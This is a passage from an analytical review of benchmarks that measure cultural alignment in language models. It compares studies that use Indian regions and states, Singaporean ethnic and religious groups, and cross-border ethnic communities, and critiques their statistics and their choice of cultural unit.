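Accuracy hardly varied by region. With half credit, all the models scored between 49 and 54 percent in every region.

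### Which region models treat as India

Results differed by region when the prompt didn't name one. For this test, Madhusudan and colleagues used 79 questions on which the regions had given at least three different answers. They gave each model those answers as multiple-choice options, without regional labels, and asked it to pick the most appropriate one for a question about "Indian cultural practices". If two regions shared an answer, each got half the credit.

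The table shows averages over the eight models. The last column is each region's share of the picks divided by the share it would get if picks were random.

| Region | Questions with an agreed answer, of 515 | Share of models' picks | Picks relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 348 | 26.9% | 1.37 |
| North | 326 | 23.7% | 1.21 |
| South | 326 | 18.5% | 0.88 |
| East | 276 | 15.2% | 0.82 |
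| West | 354 | 15.0% | 0.73 |

All eight models picked Central and North Indian answers more often than chance would predict, and Western answers less often. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 picked Eastern answers as often as chance would predict.

The reported p-values, all below 0.001, overstate how certain the lean is. The significance test treats about 2,370 picks per model as independent, but they come from 79 questions asked 30 times each. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, the repeats would add no information, and the largest test statistic would fall from 209 to 7, which is not significant. The correct value is somewhere between the two. Eight models lean the same way, which makes a fluke less likely, but they all answered the same 79 questions and probably learned from much of the same text.

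Random choice is also a debatable standard. The regions differ in population, and when a user's region is unknown, a model asked about Indian practices might reasonably choose the most common one. That choice would still fail people in the West and East more often.

Madhusudan and colleagues blame the dominance of Hindi, which is spoken mainly in the North and Centre and has far more text online than most other Indian languages. They add that models split words from rarer languages into less meaningful fragments, and that Bollywood makes northern customs look typical. These explanations are plausible but untested. Bollywood is an awkward example because the industry is based in Mumbai, in western India.

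### What a single Indian answer key would hide

Suppose a benchmark accepted only one answer per question for all of India, the one that most regions gave. For the question about discounts, that answer would be Diwali, and a model that always answered "Diwali" would get full marks. If the benchmark scored each region separately, the same answer would be right for the North, West and Centre, incomplete for the South, and wrong for the East, where shops cut their prices for Durga Puja.

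One such error is trivial, but if a model keeps choosing Central and North Indian customs, its errors affect the same people each time. A single national score can't show this. The bias could even raise the score, since an answer key built from the most common answers will often match the customs the model chooses.

An answer key that accepted any region's answer would also hide the problem, because the model would be marked correct whichever region it favoured. The researchers could see the pattern only because they had kept the five sets of answers separate.

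### Scores by state

Five regions are still very coarse for a country of India's size. *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses states and union territories instead. Its 21,853 multiple-choice questions cover 16 aspects of Indian culture, including festivals, cuisine, costume, history and sport. A team of 40 people wrote the questions from material on Wikipedia, travel and culture websites, and the *Times of India*.

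Models did relatively well on Delhi and Maharashtra, and worse on Bihar, Jharkhand and three north-eastern states (Sikkim, Arunachal Pradesh and Tripura). Maji and colleagues noticed that states with internationally known cities tended to score better. That fits the idea that models do best on the places people write about most, but the questions also differ from state to state, so those about Delhi may be easier.

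Models were less accurate at matching a custom to an Indian state than to a country. GPT-4o, the best of the 11 models, answered 80 percent of the state questions correctly, compared with 93 percent of the country questions. The scores are dated, since every model tested is from 2024 or earlier. The gap still matters because a benchmark with only country questions would have overstated GPT-4o's knowledge.

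A model can answer questions about the western state of Maharashtra correctly and still leave out its customs when asked about India in general. This could explain why Maharashtra is among the states where models score highest in SANSKRITI, while the models tested in INDICA underrepresented answers from western India.

The two benchmarks also use different sources. INDICA's answers come from residents, who described what people in their region do, while SANSKRITI's questions come from what websites have published about each state, which favours whatever a state is famous for. A model may correctly link Madhubani painting to Bihar but answer poorly on how most Biharis live. Zhou and colleagues' objection to collecting cultural information from the web applies to SANSKRITI even if every fact in it is true.

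### A province inside a country

Neither Indian benchmark compares a region with the whole country. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) allows one such comparison. AlKhamissi and colleagues' audit faulted it for using nation-states but also credited it for looking within them. *BLEnD* put the same 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work to people in 13 countries and three subnational regions: West Java in Indonesia, Assam in India, and Northern Nigeria. It has no separate sample for the whole of India or Nigeria, so only West Java can be compared with its country.

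People's answers differed very little between Indonesia and West Java. Myung and colleagues counted the words that each pair of places shared in their answers, after translation into English. The most similar pairs included Indonesia and West Java, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. The Indonesia and West Java samples both named badminton as the top indoor sport and cilok (chewy tapioca balls) as a favourite street food.

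West Javans didn't agree with each other noticeably more than Indonesians did, either. The most popular answer to a question got an average of 3.18 votes out of five in West Java and 3.20 in Indonesia. If the province were culturally much more uniform than the country, we would expect a bigger difference. West Javans did give fewer different answers per question (3.1, compared with 4.3), but so did most of the groups the researchers recruited directly, so the difference may reflect recruitment more than culture.

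The models, by contrast, did much worse on West Java than on Indonesia. GPT-4 answered 77.5 percent of the questions correctly for Indonesia and 55.8 percent for West Java. However, it answered the Indonesia questions in Indonesian and the West Java questions in Sundanese, the province's main local language, so the region and the language changed together. Across the models, English prompts worked better than Sundanese ones for West Java, which suggests that the models' weak Sundanese explains at least part of the gap.

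These scores are from 2024. Newer models may well have better Sundanese, but the kind of mistake GPT-4 made may last longer. It often answered questions about West Javan food with "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the question was, so naming the region led it to a regional stereotype.

### What a region still averages together

Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that customs may vary with religion, caste, gender, and urban or rural life inside each region. Their data also suggest that regions are far from uniform. Across the 611 original questions and five regions, respondents within a region agreed on an answer in 1,630 of 3,055 cases, or 53 percent. Agreement was least common in East India, which the researchers read as a sign of greater diversity there.

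The four-of-five rule also removes minorities from the regions where respondents do agree. Suppose four Hindus and one Muslim are asked which festival brings relatives together. If the Hindus say Diwali and the Muslim says Eid, the key records Diwali as the region's custom. A Muslim in the next region might also say Eid and be left out in the same way. The data would then show one custom for each region and omit the one that Muslims in both regions share. Differences between castes could be lost similarly on a question about which meat, if any, goes into traditional dishes.

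Five people can't represent such large populations. South India contains five states and three union territories, so at least three of the eight had no respondent. Recruiting through Prolific probably also favoured people who speak English and spend time online. BLEnD's subnational samples have the same weakness. All five West Javan respondents were under 30, and all five Assamese respondents were women, four of them with master's degrees.

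More respondents would help, especially if researchers recorded each person's religion, caste and type of settlement. They could then test whether a Muslim in Kerala answers more like a Hindu neighbour or a Muslim in Uttar Pradesh. The result could easily differ between questions about food and questions about traffic.

None of these datasets can show whether India's regions differ in their values. People who give new parents bangles may care as much about family as people who give them clothes, and people with the same wedding customs may disagree about divorce. INDICA's 39.4 percent therefore can't be compared with the shares of variance that survey researchers report. Desmet and colleagues did measure attitudes and found that ethnic groups accounted for little of the disagreement within India, so customs could vary strongly by region even if values do not.

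## What changes when the unit is an ethnic, religious or age group: Singapore

Singapore is a single city, so region matters much less there than in India, but its people belong to several ethnic groups and follow several religions. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can answer survey questions as members of these groups. Most of the questions are about values and attitudes, rather than customs as in INDICA, so the study is closer to the usual comparisons between countries.

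### Sorting 2,012 people into 98 groups

Tan and colleagues used 214 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which interviewed 2,012 people in Singapore. They divided the respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and then by every pair of these traits, so the same person appears in several groups. For example, a 30-year-old Chinese Buddhist woman is in the groups for women, Buddhists, Chinese women and Buddhists aged 25 to 34, among others.

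They kept only groups with at least 30 respondents, which left 98. Each group's modal answer to a question served as its correct answer.

To measure how much the groups disagree, they created the Modal Diversity Score. It compares groups of the same type, such as the seven religious categories:

score = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*) / log₂(min(*S*, *C*))

Here *p*(*m*) is the share of groups whose modal answer is *m*, *S* is the number of groups, and *C* is the number of answer options. The numerator is the Shannon entropy, which grows as the groups spread over more answers. The denominator is the highest possible entropy, so the score is 0 if every group has the same modal answer and 1 if the modal answers are spread as widely as possible.

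Suppose four of the seven religious groups favour 8 on a ten-point question and the other three favour 3. The entropy is 0.99 and the maximum is log₂ 7, or 2.81, so the score is 0.35.

The score would still be 0.35 if the three groups favoured 7 instead of 3, because it doesn't account for the distance between answers. It also doesn't account for how many people in each group chose the modal answer, so two groups with nearly identical answers can count as disagreeing if a few people determine the modal answer in one of them.

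### Religion divides the groups most

Tan and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 topics and averaged the scores. As a check, they also calculated the Wasserstein distance between groups, which is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one group's distribution into another's. The table shows six of the topics.

| Topic | Modal Diversity Score | Distance between groups, as a share of the scale |
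|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 0.318 | 14.7% |
| Science and technology | 0.292 | 5.0% |
| Political culture and regimes | 0.259 | 5.6% |
| Political interest and participation | 0.173 | 8.1% |
| Ethical values | 0.109 | 6.6% |
| Social capital, trust and membership | 0.084 | 5.1% |

Religious values came first on both measures, partly because many of the groups are defined by religion and the questions include how often people attend religious services.

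The two measures otherwise rank the topics very differently, with a correlation of 0.09. Science and technology came second on the Modal Diversity Score but tenth on distance, probably because people spread their answers over a ten-point scale, so several options are almost equally popular and small differences change which one is most common. Ethical values showed the reverse pattern, with groups often sharing a modal answer but differing more in how many people chose something else.

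On a scale from 1 to 10, the distance between the groups is about 1.3 points for religious values. It is at most 0.7 points for every other topic, so the groups' answers must overlap heavily. Desmet and colleagues likewise found that differences between ethnic groups explained little of the disagreement within a country.

Some individual questions still produced recognisable divisions. When asked whether taxing the rich to subsidise the poor is essential to democracy, men and women aged 25 to 34 most often chose 5 out of 10, while those over 65 most often chose 10. When asked how much they worried about a war involving Singapore, women aged 35 and over mostly chose "very much", while men of all ages and younger women mostly chose "not much".

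All the groups agreed on 49 of the 214 questions. At least some of these are about experience rather than values, such as whether the respondent had been a victim of crime in the past year.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether small samples had created false disagreement. They compared each group's size with the lead of its most popular answer over the second most popular, and found no correlation (−0.007). This is weak evidence against false disagreement, because the same lead is less reliable in a smaller group. Suppose 35 percent of a population prefers one answer and 30 percent prefers another. A random sample of 1,500 would put the two in the wrong order less than 1 percent of the time, but a sample of 30 would about a third of the time.

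### How well models predict a group's answer

Each prompt told the model to answer as "a typical Singaporean" with one or two stated traits, such as Chinese and Buddhist. GPT-4.1, the best of the four OpenAI models tested, gave the group's most common answer 57.4 percent of the time. Newer models may do better.

Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters on 50 groups, including all those defined by a single trait and those that paired sex with another trait. They tested the models on the other 48 groups, which combined age with religion, age with ethnicity, or ethnicity with religion.

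Average accuracy on these unseen combinations rose from 45.0 to 62.4 percent. The reported gain of "17.4 percent" is in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 39 percent. Phi-4-mini gained only 2.9 points, while Sailor2, a model built for South-East Asian languages, rose from 35.6 to 72.0 percent and overtook GPT-4.1.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to build a persona from its parts. But six of the eight "unseen" groups that combine ethnicity with religion include about 95 percent or more of the people in a training group. For example, 517 of the 525 Buddhists are Chinese, so training a model on the Buddhists' answers is nearly the same as training it on the Chinese Buddhists' answers. Similarly, 109 of the 111 Hindus are Indian, and 227 of the 236 Malays are Muslim.

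This overlap can't explain the whole improvement. Groups that combine age with religion overlap less with the training groups, and accuracy on them still rose by 16.4 points.

A simpler explanation is that the models learned the usual Singaporean answer to each question and largely ignored the persona. The test used the same 214 questions as the training, so ignoring the persona would work on any question where most groups share a modal answer, as they often do. When six of seven groups agree on a question with at least seven options, the Modal Diversity Score is 0.21, and the average over all questions was lower, at 0.187. Giving every group the most common modal answer would probably be right at least 70 percent of the time, about as often as the best fine-tuned models.

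Tan and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also don't test a prompt that says only "Singaporean", so the study can't show how much the group labels add beyond the country's name. Giving the fine-tuned models false labels, as Wang did with countries, would show whether the labels affect their answers. Testing the models on new questions would show whether they had learned anything about the groups beyond the survey's answers.

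### Which personas gained most

Before fine-tuning, the seven models were most accurate for Protestants and least accurate for Malays. The table gives average accuracy for some of the single-trait groups.

| Persona | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 44.8% | 65.8% |
| Women | 44.5% | 63.8% |
| Chinese | 44.1% | 66.6% |
| South Asian | 44.6% | 66.2% |
| Malay | 41.1% | 60.9% |
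| Protestant | 50.7% | 66.7% |
| Muslim | 45.1% | 62.6% |
| Buddhist | 43.4% | 62.8% |
| Aged 16–24 | 47.5% | 65.2% |
| Aged 35–44 | 43.3% | 62.8% |
| Aged 65 and over | 45.1% | 61.5% |

Tan and colleagues say that models better emulate "young, male, Chinese, and Christian personas". These figures most strongly support the claim about Christians. Models emulated men only 0.3 points better than women before fine-tuning, and emulated South Asians slightly better than the Chinese. They emulated the youngest group best, but people over 65 better than those aged 35 to 44. Wightman and colleagues also found that, among Europeans, models fitted Protestants best, and they saw no consistent pattern by generation.

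Fine-tuning helped every group, but not equally. Malays started 3.0 points behind the Chinese and ended 5.7 points behind. People over 65 gained the least of any age group and fell from third of six to last. Part of the Malay gap could be due to noisier data, because the Malays' modal answers come from 236 people and the Chinese ones from about 1,550.

The training data had the same number of questions for each group. Tan and colleagues suggest that some groups are easier to learn because their values are more consistent or closer to the text the models had already been trained on. They think developers may need to train more heavily on the groups that models serve badly, or penalise unequal results during training.

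### Did fine-tuning make the models less fair?

Accuracy doesn't reflect how far off a wrong answer is, so Tan and colleagues also measured the average distance between a model's answer and the group's most common answer, as a percentage of the scale. Fine-tuning reduced this average from about 27 to 17 percent.

To compare groups, they divided the difference between the highest and lowest figures by the highest. After fine-tuning, this gap shrank from 0.240 to 0.179 for accuracy but grew from 0.280 to 0.336 for error. They conclude that fine-tuning widened the disparity between groups on the distance-aware measure.

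That conclusion depends on dividing by the highest figure. The 27 groups that combine age with religion show why. The figures below are averages over the seven models.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest accuracy | 50.9% and 40.6% | 68.4% and 55.8% |
| Accuracy gap in percentage points | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| Accuracy gap as a share of the highest | 20% | 18% |
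| Highest and lowest error | 31.9% and 21.2% | 21.3% and 13.5% |
| Error gap in percentage points | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| Error gap as a share of the highest | 34% | 37% |

For these groups, the error gap grew in relative terms but shrank in percentage points, while the accuracy gap did the opposite. Both ways of measuring the gap are reasonable. After fine-tuning, the model's error is highest for Muslims aged 55 to 64. They get better answers than before, and their error is closer in percentage points to that of the best-served group. But their error is now 1.6 times that of the best-served group, whereas the ratio between the highest and lowest group errors was 1.5 before fine-tuning.

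Tan and colleagues' broader point holds on either measure. Average accuracy improved a great deal, but the average doesn't show that older Muslims gained less than most other groups.

### From numbers to conversation

People rarely ask a chatbot for a number from 1 to 10, so Tan and colleagues also had the models explain their views in prose. Another language model, Mistral Small 3.1, compared each answer with GPT-4.1's answer to the same prompt. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the two were equally good.

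Little of the improvement carried over to the models' explanations. Fine-tuning raised the average win rate by 2.2 points for expressing the right values and by 1.1 points overall, but lowered it by 0.6 points for sounding like the persona. Sailor2 improved most on values, from 34 to 42 percent. It was nearly 15 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 at choosing the right number, but its explanations still lost to GPT-4.1's more often than they won.

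The prompts also listed the survey's answer options, so even this test was easier than a normal conversation. A model could pick an option it had learned and then write an explanation to fit it.

The judge is another weak point. Three people who were Singaporean or had lived there for at least five years checked 100 comparisons. They agreed with the judge about values roughly as much as they agreed with each other, but agreement about the persona was lower.

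One published example shows both problems. The models played a Buddhist woman who was asked whether the government should have the right to collect information about people without their knowledge. The real group's most common answer was "definitely should not". Both models answered "probably should", and the judge rated both as reasonably well aligned with the group's values. It preferred GPT-4.1's answer, citing local expressions such as "leh" and "lah". A model can evidently sound Singaporean to the judge while giving an opinion that doesn't match the group's.

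### When the groups run out of people

Defining a group by two traits still leaves out a lot about its members. A Muslim woman aged 30, for example, belongs to the group of women aged 25 to 34, whose most common answer to the question about attending religious services was "never". The survey is far too small to fix this by combining all four traits.

Two sexes, six age bands, three ethnic groups and seven religious categories make 2 × 6 × 3 × 7 = 252 combinations. If the 2,012 respondents were spread evenly, each combination would have about eight people, well below the study's minimum of 30. Reaching 30 in every combination would take at least 7,560 respondents, and more if they were spread unevenly.

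Only two combinations of ethnicity and religion, Chinese Buddhists and Chinese people with no religion, are large enough to average 30 people per group when split further by sex and age. Even a group of 30 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Even combining two traits leaves many groups with too few respondents. Three ethnic groups and seven religious categories make 21 possible combinations, but only eight had enough respondents. Tan and colleagues had to drop the 15 Indian Protestants, 14 Indian Catholics and eight Chinese Muslims. Combined labels would be most informative for people like these, because neither "Chinese" nor "Muslim" alone is likely to describe a Chinese Muslim well. For Chinese Buddhists, a group large enough to include, the combined label adds almost nothing to "Buddhist".

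A researcher can avoid small groups by describing each respondent to the model in full and comparing its answers with that person's own. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) did this for American respondents to the World Values Survey, using personas with up to eight traits, such as age, occupation, religion and ethnicity. The researchers asked two open-weight models 31 questions with and without the personas, covering more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

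The personas did not clearly improve the answers overall and often made them significantly worse. Answers to most questions hardly changed, while the largest distortions affected a few questions and underrepresented groups. The models were small, one was the fairly old Llama 2, and each answered only once per prompt. Still, the result suggests that adding traits doesn't reliably help.

### What the modal answer leaves out

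Training on modal answers causes the same problem for smaller groups as for countries, because the model learns to give everyone in a group the group's most popular answer, even if most of them chose something else. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may silence minorities within the groups, and that the model could treat group membership as determining what people think. They suggest training on the whole distribution of answers instead. That would preserve the disagreement on each question, but it would need more respondents per group, because estimating the share who chose each of ten options takes more data than finding the most popular one.

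### Ethnic categories and the state

Singapore's government also sorts its people into four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Others (CMIO). People register a race based on their ancestry. The government combines the more than 200 registered races into these four groups for policy, according to *Reviewing the Chinese-Malay-Indian-Others (CMIO) Race Model* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs.

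The four categories are broad. The *Glossary of Terms and Definitions* from SingStat, the national statistics office, counts people of Javanese and Boyanese origin as Malays. "Indians" include Tamils, Sikhs and people of Pakistani, Bangladeshi or Sri Lankan origin. Filipinos, Arabs and Eurasians are all "Others".

The World Values Survey data used somewhat different labels, with separate codes for Eurasians and Caucasians. But after Tan and colleagues applied their minimum group size of 30, the three ethnic groups left closely matched the state's first three. The other 37 people, about 2 percent of the sample, appear only in groups defined by other traits. The study therefore still relies on political categories when it replaces "Singaporean" with "Malay", as we would expect from Gupta and Ferguson's argument about tribes.

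The government also uses the categories to maintain an ethnic mix in public housing and to ensure that minorities are represented in parliament. Kwek writes in *Race(d) Categories, Racial(-izied) Policies* that the system assigns every resident a racial identity and organises much of public life. If the state treats people as Malay at school and when they look for a home, the label could come to predict some of their opinions, whatever its origins.

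The ministry says the system "does not prescribe one's racial identity", but concedes there is some truth in the criticism that it is simplistic and rigid. It also cites a 2021 survey in which 87 percent of residents considered race important to their identity. This finding supports asking people about ethnicity, though someone who values being Boyanese may not feel well described by "Malay".

Mixed families fit the categories least well. Children born since 2011 to parents of different races can be registered with a double-barrelled race, according to the Immigration & Checkpoints Authority. But officials use only the first part to assign mother-tongue classes and apply housing quotas, so a child registered as Malay-Chinese counts as Malay for both purposes, as the government site AskGov explains in *What is the double-barrelled race option for birth registration?*.

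Younger people are much less satisfied with this arrangement. *The CMIO model is still useful for favoured policy outcomes*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, describes a survey in which 51.6 percent of people aged 18 to 35 wanted to modify the system, compared with 12.6 percent of those over 65. Ethnicity may therefore describe young Singaporeans less well than it describes their grandparents, even when both report the same ethnicity on a form.

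A study could let people choose several ethnicities or describe themselves in their own words, but this would make the groups even smaller. Value profiles like those of Abels and colleagues would avoid the need to choose a category, provided the researchers knew some of each person's opinions. Religion depends less on the state than ethnicity does, since SingStat records whatever religion people declare, but the figures include people who don't practise. Because 96 percent of the Malay respondents are Muslim, the survey can't reliably separate the effect of being Malay from that of being Muslim.

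## What changes when the unit crosses borders

The Kurds, the Sami, the Rohingya and many migrant communities have long lived in several states, unlike the regions of India and the ethnic groups of Singapore, which each lie inside one. Country labels split such a community between states and group its members in each state with everyone else there. A benchmark that scores each country separately can't show whether a model recognises the community.

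### Nine communities on China's south-western border

*Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) examines how language models describe nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border. The communities include the Wa of China and Myanmar, the Dai and their Tai-speaking relatives in Thailand and Laos, and the Hani, whose counterparts in Thailand are called Akha. All nine are among China's 56 official ethnic groups, or *minzu*, a classification the government began in the 1950s.

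Sun and colleagues looked for what they call identity ossification, in which a model treats an identity that spans borders as fixed and belonging to one nation-state. A model could say only true things about the Wa in Yunnan, the Chinese province where many of them live, and still do this by leaving the reader thinking that the Wa are simply a Chinese people.

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers wrote a reference card for each community, covering where its members live, what they call themselves, how they migrated, and which customs and beliefs they share across the border.
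2. They wrote 11 open questions per community in both English and Chinese, such as "Describe the history of the Dai people".
3. They paired each open question with a yes-or-no question about a cross-border fact on the card. They asked the two separately, so that neither could influence the answer to the other.
4. A language model, Claude Sonnet, scored every open answer from 4 to 12. An answer earned one to three points on each of four criteria: describing ties across the border, accepting that identity can be fluid, recognising shared origins, and making the community the subject instead of a state.
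5. Another version of Claude labelled the answers with five patterns that the researchers had found by reading low-scoring ones.

The main test used GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which gave 396 pairs of answers. An answer could show more than one of the patterns:

- It presents the community as a Chinese minority and leaves out or plays down the people across the border (66 answers).
- It mentions those people only as an afterthought (66).
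- It reduces a question about identity to official registration (19).
- It denies or limits a tradition that the card records as shared (18).
- It replaces the subject with statements about government policy on minorities (14, all from DeepSeek).

At least one pattern appeared in 130 answers (32.8 percent). The rate was 10.1 percent for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6 percent for DeepSeek in Chinese. The other two combinations of model and language averaged about 29 percent. The rate also varied by community, from 14 percent for the Jingpo (Kachin) to 48 percent for the Dulong (Rawang). Both models ossified identities more often in Chinese than in English, as did the three models in a follow-up test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

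### Knowing a fact and leaving it out

In one case, a model answered yes when asked whether the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then wrote that there was no cross-border connection when given an open question about that culture. Such contradictions can arise because the yes-or-no question supplies the connection and the model only has to recognise it, whereas the open question leaves the model to select what to mention. Much of its training text probably describes these communities through their official Chinese categories. The model may therefore tend to continue "The Wa are" with "one of China's ethnic minorities", even if it has also learned about the Wa in Myanmar.

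To test whether missing knowledge causes ossification, Sun and colleagues compared scores on the open questions. If it does, answers should score lower where the model got the paired fact wrong.

| Answers compared | Average score, fact right | Average score, fact wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 8.50 (316 answers) | 8.35 (80) |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.99 (180) | 8.59 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.84 (136) | 8.29 (62) |
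| DeepSeek-V3.2, English only | 8.20 (69) | 9.37 (30) |

The overall difference was tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.696). In the follow-up test, answers scored slightly higher where the model got the fact wrong (8.79 compared with 8.45), but that difference wasn't significant either. Sun and colleagues conclude that ossification is mainly a matter of framing, but add that finding no association "constrains rather than confirms" this interpretation.

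### How well the design supports that reading

The counts give some direct evidence that getting the fact right is not enough to prevent ossification. The models got 80 facts wrong but ossified 130 answers, so they had the fact right in at least 50 of the ossified answers.

A right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. Each yes-or-no question asks about a connection that the card documents, so the correct answer is presumably almost always "yes", and a model that tends to agree would pass without knowing anything. Sun and colleagues reversed the order of the options, which changed only three of 331 stable answers, but asking about some false connections would be a better check. The answers were also unstable. DeepSeek gave the same answer three times in a row to only 72 percent of the Chinese questions.

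The comparison of scores is also too imprecise to rule out a role for knowledge. Going by the p-value, knowing the fact could plausibly lower the score by about 0.6 points or raise it by about 0.9. The upper figure is nearly as large as the roughly one-point gap between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek.

The mix of questions could also hide an effect. One open-ended question asks whether the Dai Water Splashing Festival and the Thai festival of Songkran are the same, which brings both countries into the question. Another asks what religion the Dai practise and mentions neither country. If the harder facts were paired with questions like the first, answers would score well there even when the model lacked the knowledge. Comparing different models' answers to the same question would avoid this.

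The names used for the communities matter too. According to the researchers' own card, "Dai" is the official Chinese category and "Tai" is the broader term, but none of the 11 English questions about the Dai uses "Tai". DeepSeek wrote in Chinese that the De'ang mainly live in Yunnan and "in addition" in northern Myanmar. Sun and colleagues treat this as marginalizing Myanmar, but it is a reasonable answer if "De'ang" means the group on China's official list. If the name means the whole community, the answer could be factually wrong, which would point to a gap in knowledge. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese has a ready-made national category for all nine communities, so the higher rates in Chinese may not be due to the language itself.

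Nine people, each with ties to one of the communities and training in ethnology, scored 144 of the answers and agreed fairly well with Claude (an intraclass correlation of 0.75, where 1 is perfect). However, they used the same reference cards as Claude, and the correlation covers the scores from 4 to 12, not the pattern labels used to calculate the headline percentages.

Missing knowledge seems to explain some failures. All five models got one fact about the Lahu wrong in both languages. In four other cases, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek were both right in English but wrong in Chinese, so a question's language can affect which facts a model retrieves as well as how it presents them. The study makes a good case that yes-or-no tests miss ossification, but a weaker case that framing causes it. A stronger test would be to state the cross-border fact in the open question and check whether the answer still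 centred on China.

### Language and its "dominant culture"

Language is an obvious alternative for communities that cross borders, because speakers often share it on both sides. Researchers who use it as a proxy usually still have a country in mind. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, state the two assumptions that this requires:

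- **From language to culture:** a language can stand for its dominant culture, even if several cultures use it. They note that French from France gets more attention than French from Senegal, and suggest that prompting in a local dialect could help.
- **From culture to language:** people in a culture mostly write in one dominant language. They acknowledge exceptions, such as Egyptians who give their opinions online in English.

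The researchers tested whether models match Egyptians' answers better when prompted in Arabic and Americans' answers better when prompted in English. They selected 303 Egyptians and 303 Americans from the World Values Survey, matched on sex, age, class, education and marital status. Each persona prompt gave these traits and the person's region. The models answered 30 questions, and the researchers dropped cases where both members of a matched pair had given the same answer. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for near misses.

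| Model | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

The country's main language gave the better match in six of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 3.4 points. Even in Arabic, GPT-3.5 matched Egyptians far worse than it matched Americans. All four models are old, so newer ones could respond differently. The study included no other Arabic-speaking country, so it can't show whether Arabic moved the answers towards Egypt in particular. Moroccans and Jordanians might have matched the Arabic answers just as well.

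Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, prompted six models from Google and OpenAI in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese without naming a country. They asked the models to imagine surveying random people about a topic, calculated the share of imagined people in favour of it, and correlated these shares with real ones from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

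Even when a language is used mainly in one country, models answering in it didn't always reflect that country's opinions. In Dutch, which many Belgians also speak, five of the six models matched Americans' opinions better than Dutch people's, and in Danish, three matched Americans' opinions better than Danes'. In English, all six were closer to the United States than to English-speaking countries in general. None leaned toward American opinions in Portuguese, which has native speakers in both Portugal and Brazil.

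Better language skills didn't reliably bring models closer to local opinion. Google's models matched it better as their skills improved, but OpenAI's did so only in English and got significantly worse in Dutch. A stronger predictor was self-consistency, meaning whether a model took similar positions when researchers repeated a topic in different words. The highest correlation with any population was only about 0.4.

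Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that "examining alignment at the national level may be too simplistic", especially for languages that many cultures share. Their results are better evidence against using language as a proxy for a country than against using the country itself. They compared models with countries, all speakers of a language, and the whole world, but not with smaller groups. Models that give inconsistent answers will match any population poorly, so smaller groups wouldn't necessarily have matched better.

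Other tests suggest that the language of a prompt is an unreliable cultural signal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared models in five languages and found mostly secular and self-expressive answers in every language except Hindi, in which some models gave more traditional ones. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) studied how models describe symptoms of depression. Prompting in the local language brought the descriptions closer to people's symptoms in 15 of 30 settings, but the overall effect was not significant. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, switching to the user's language moved Claude and Gemini in opposite directions.

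### A subculture in two languages

A community can also cross a border without migration or a shared language. *JiraiBench* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2025) covers "Jirai" (Japanese for "landmine"), an online subculture that began in Japan and spread to Chinese speakers. It uses 10,419 Chinese and 5,000 Japanese social media posts to test whether models can detect signs of drug overdose, eating disorders and self-harm. The task is content moderation, so it measures whether models understand what members write, not whether they share the members' values.

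Surprisingly, some models judged Chinese posts better when their instructions were in Japanese. The table shows the average score across the three behaviours, where 1 is perfect and guessing would get about 0.29.

| Model | Chinese posts, Chinese instructions | Chinese posts, Japanese instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
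| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on Chinese posts | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Xiao and colleagues suggest that Japanese instructions help the model draw on the subculture's Japanese origins. In the abstract of the conference version, Xiao, He and colleagues (2026) repeat that cultural context can matter more than linguistic similarity. But the pattern held only for the two smallest untrained models, and Llama's gain was very small. When the instructions included two examples, Chinese worked better for both models, so a general cultural explanation seems premature.

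The fine-tuned model is more relevant to the choice of unit. Training on 3,000 Chinese posts raised Qwen's score on Japanese posts from 0.43 to 0.52 with Japanese instructions, as we would expect if members of the subculture express distress in similar ways in both languages. But with Chinese instructions, the score fell from 0.41 to 0.35. Some of the gain may also come from practice at the task. Training on posts by Chinese speakers outside the subculture would help separate the effect of practice from that of shared ways of expressing distress.

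In their benchmark audit, AlKhamissi and colleagues describe JiraiBench as examining diasporic communities. That is misleading if "diaspora" means migrants and their descendants, because the people it studies share an online subculture, not a homeland they or their families left.

### Why surveys rarely capture a diaspora

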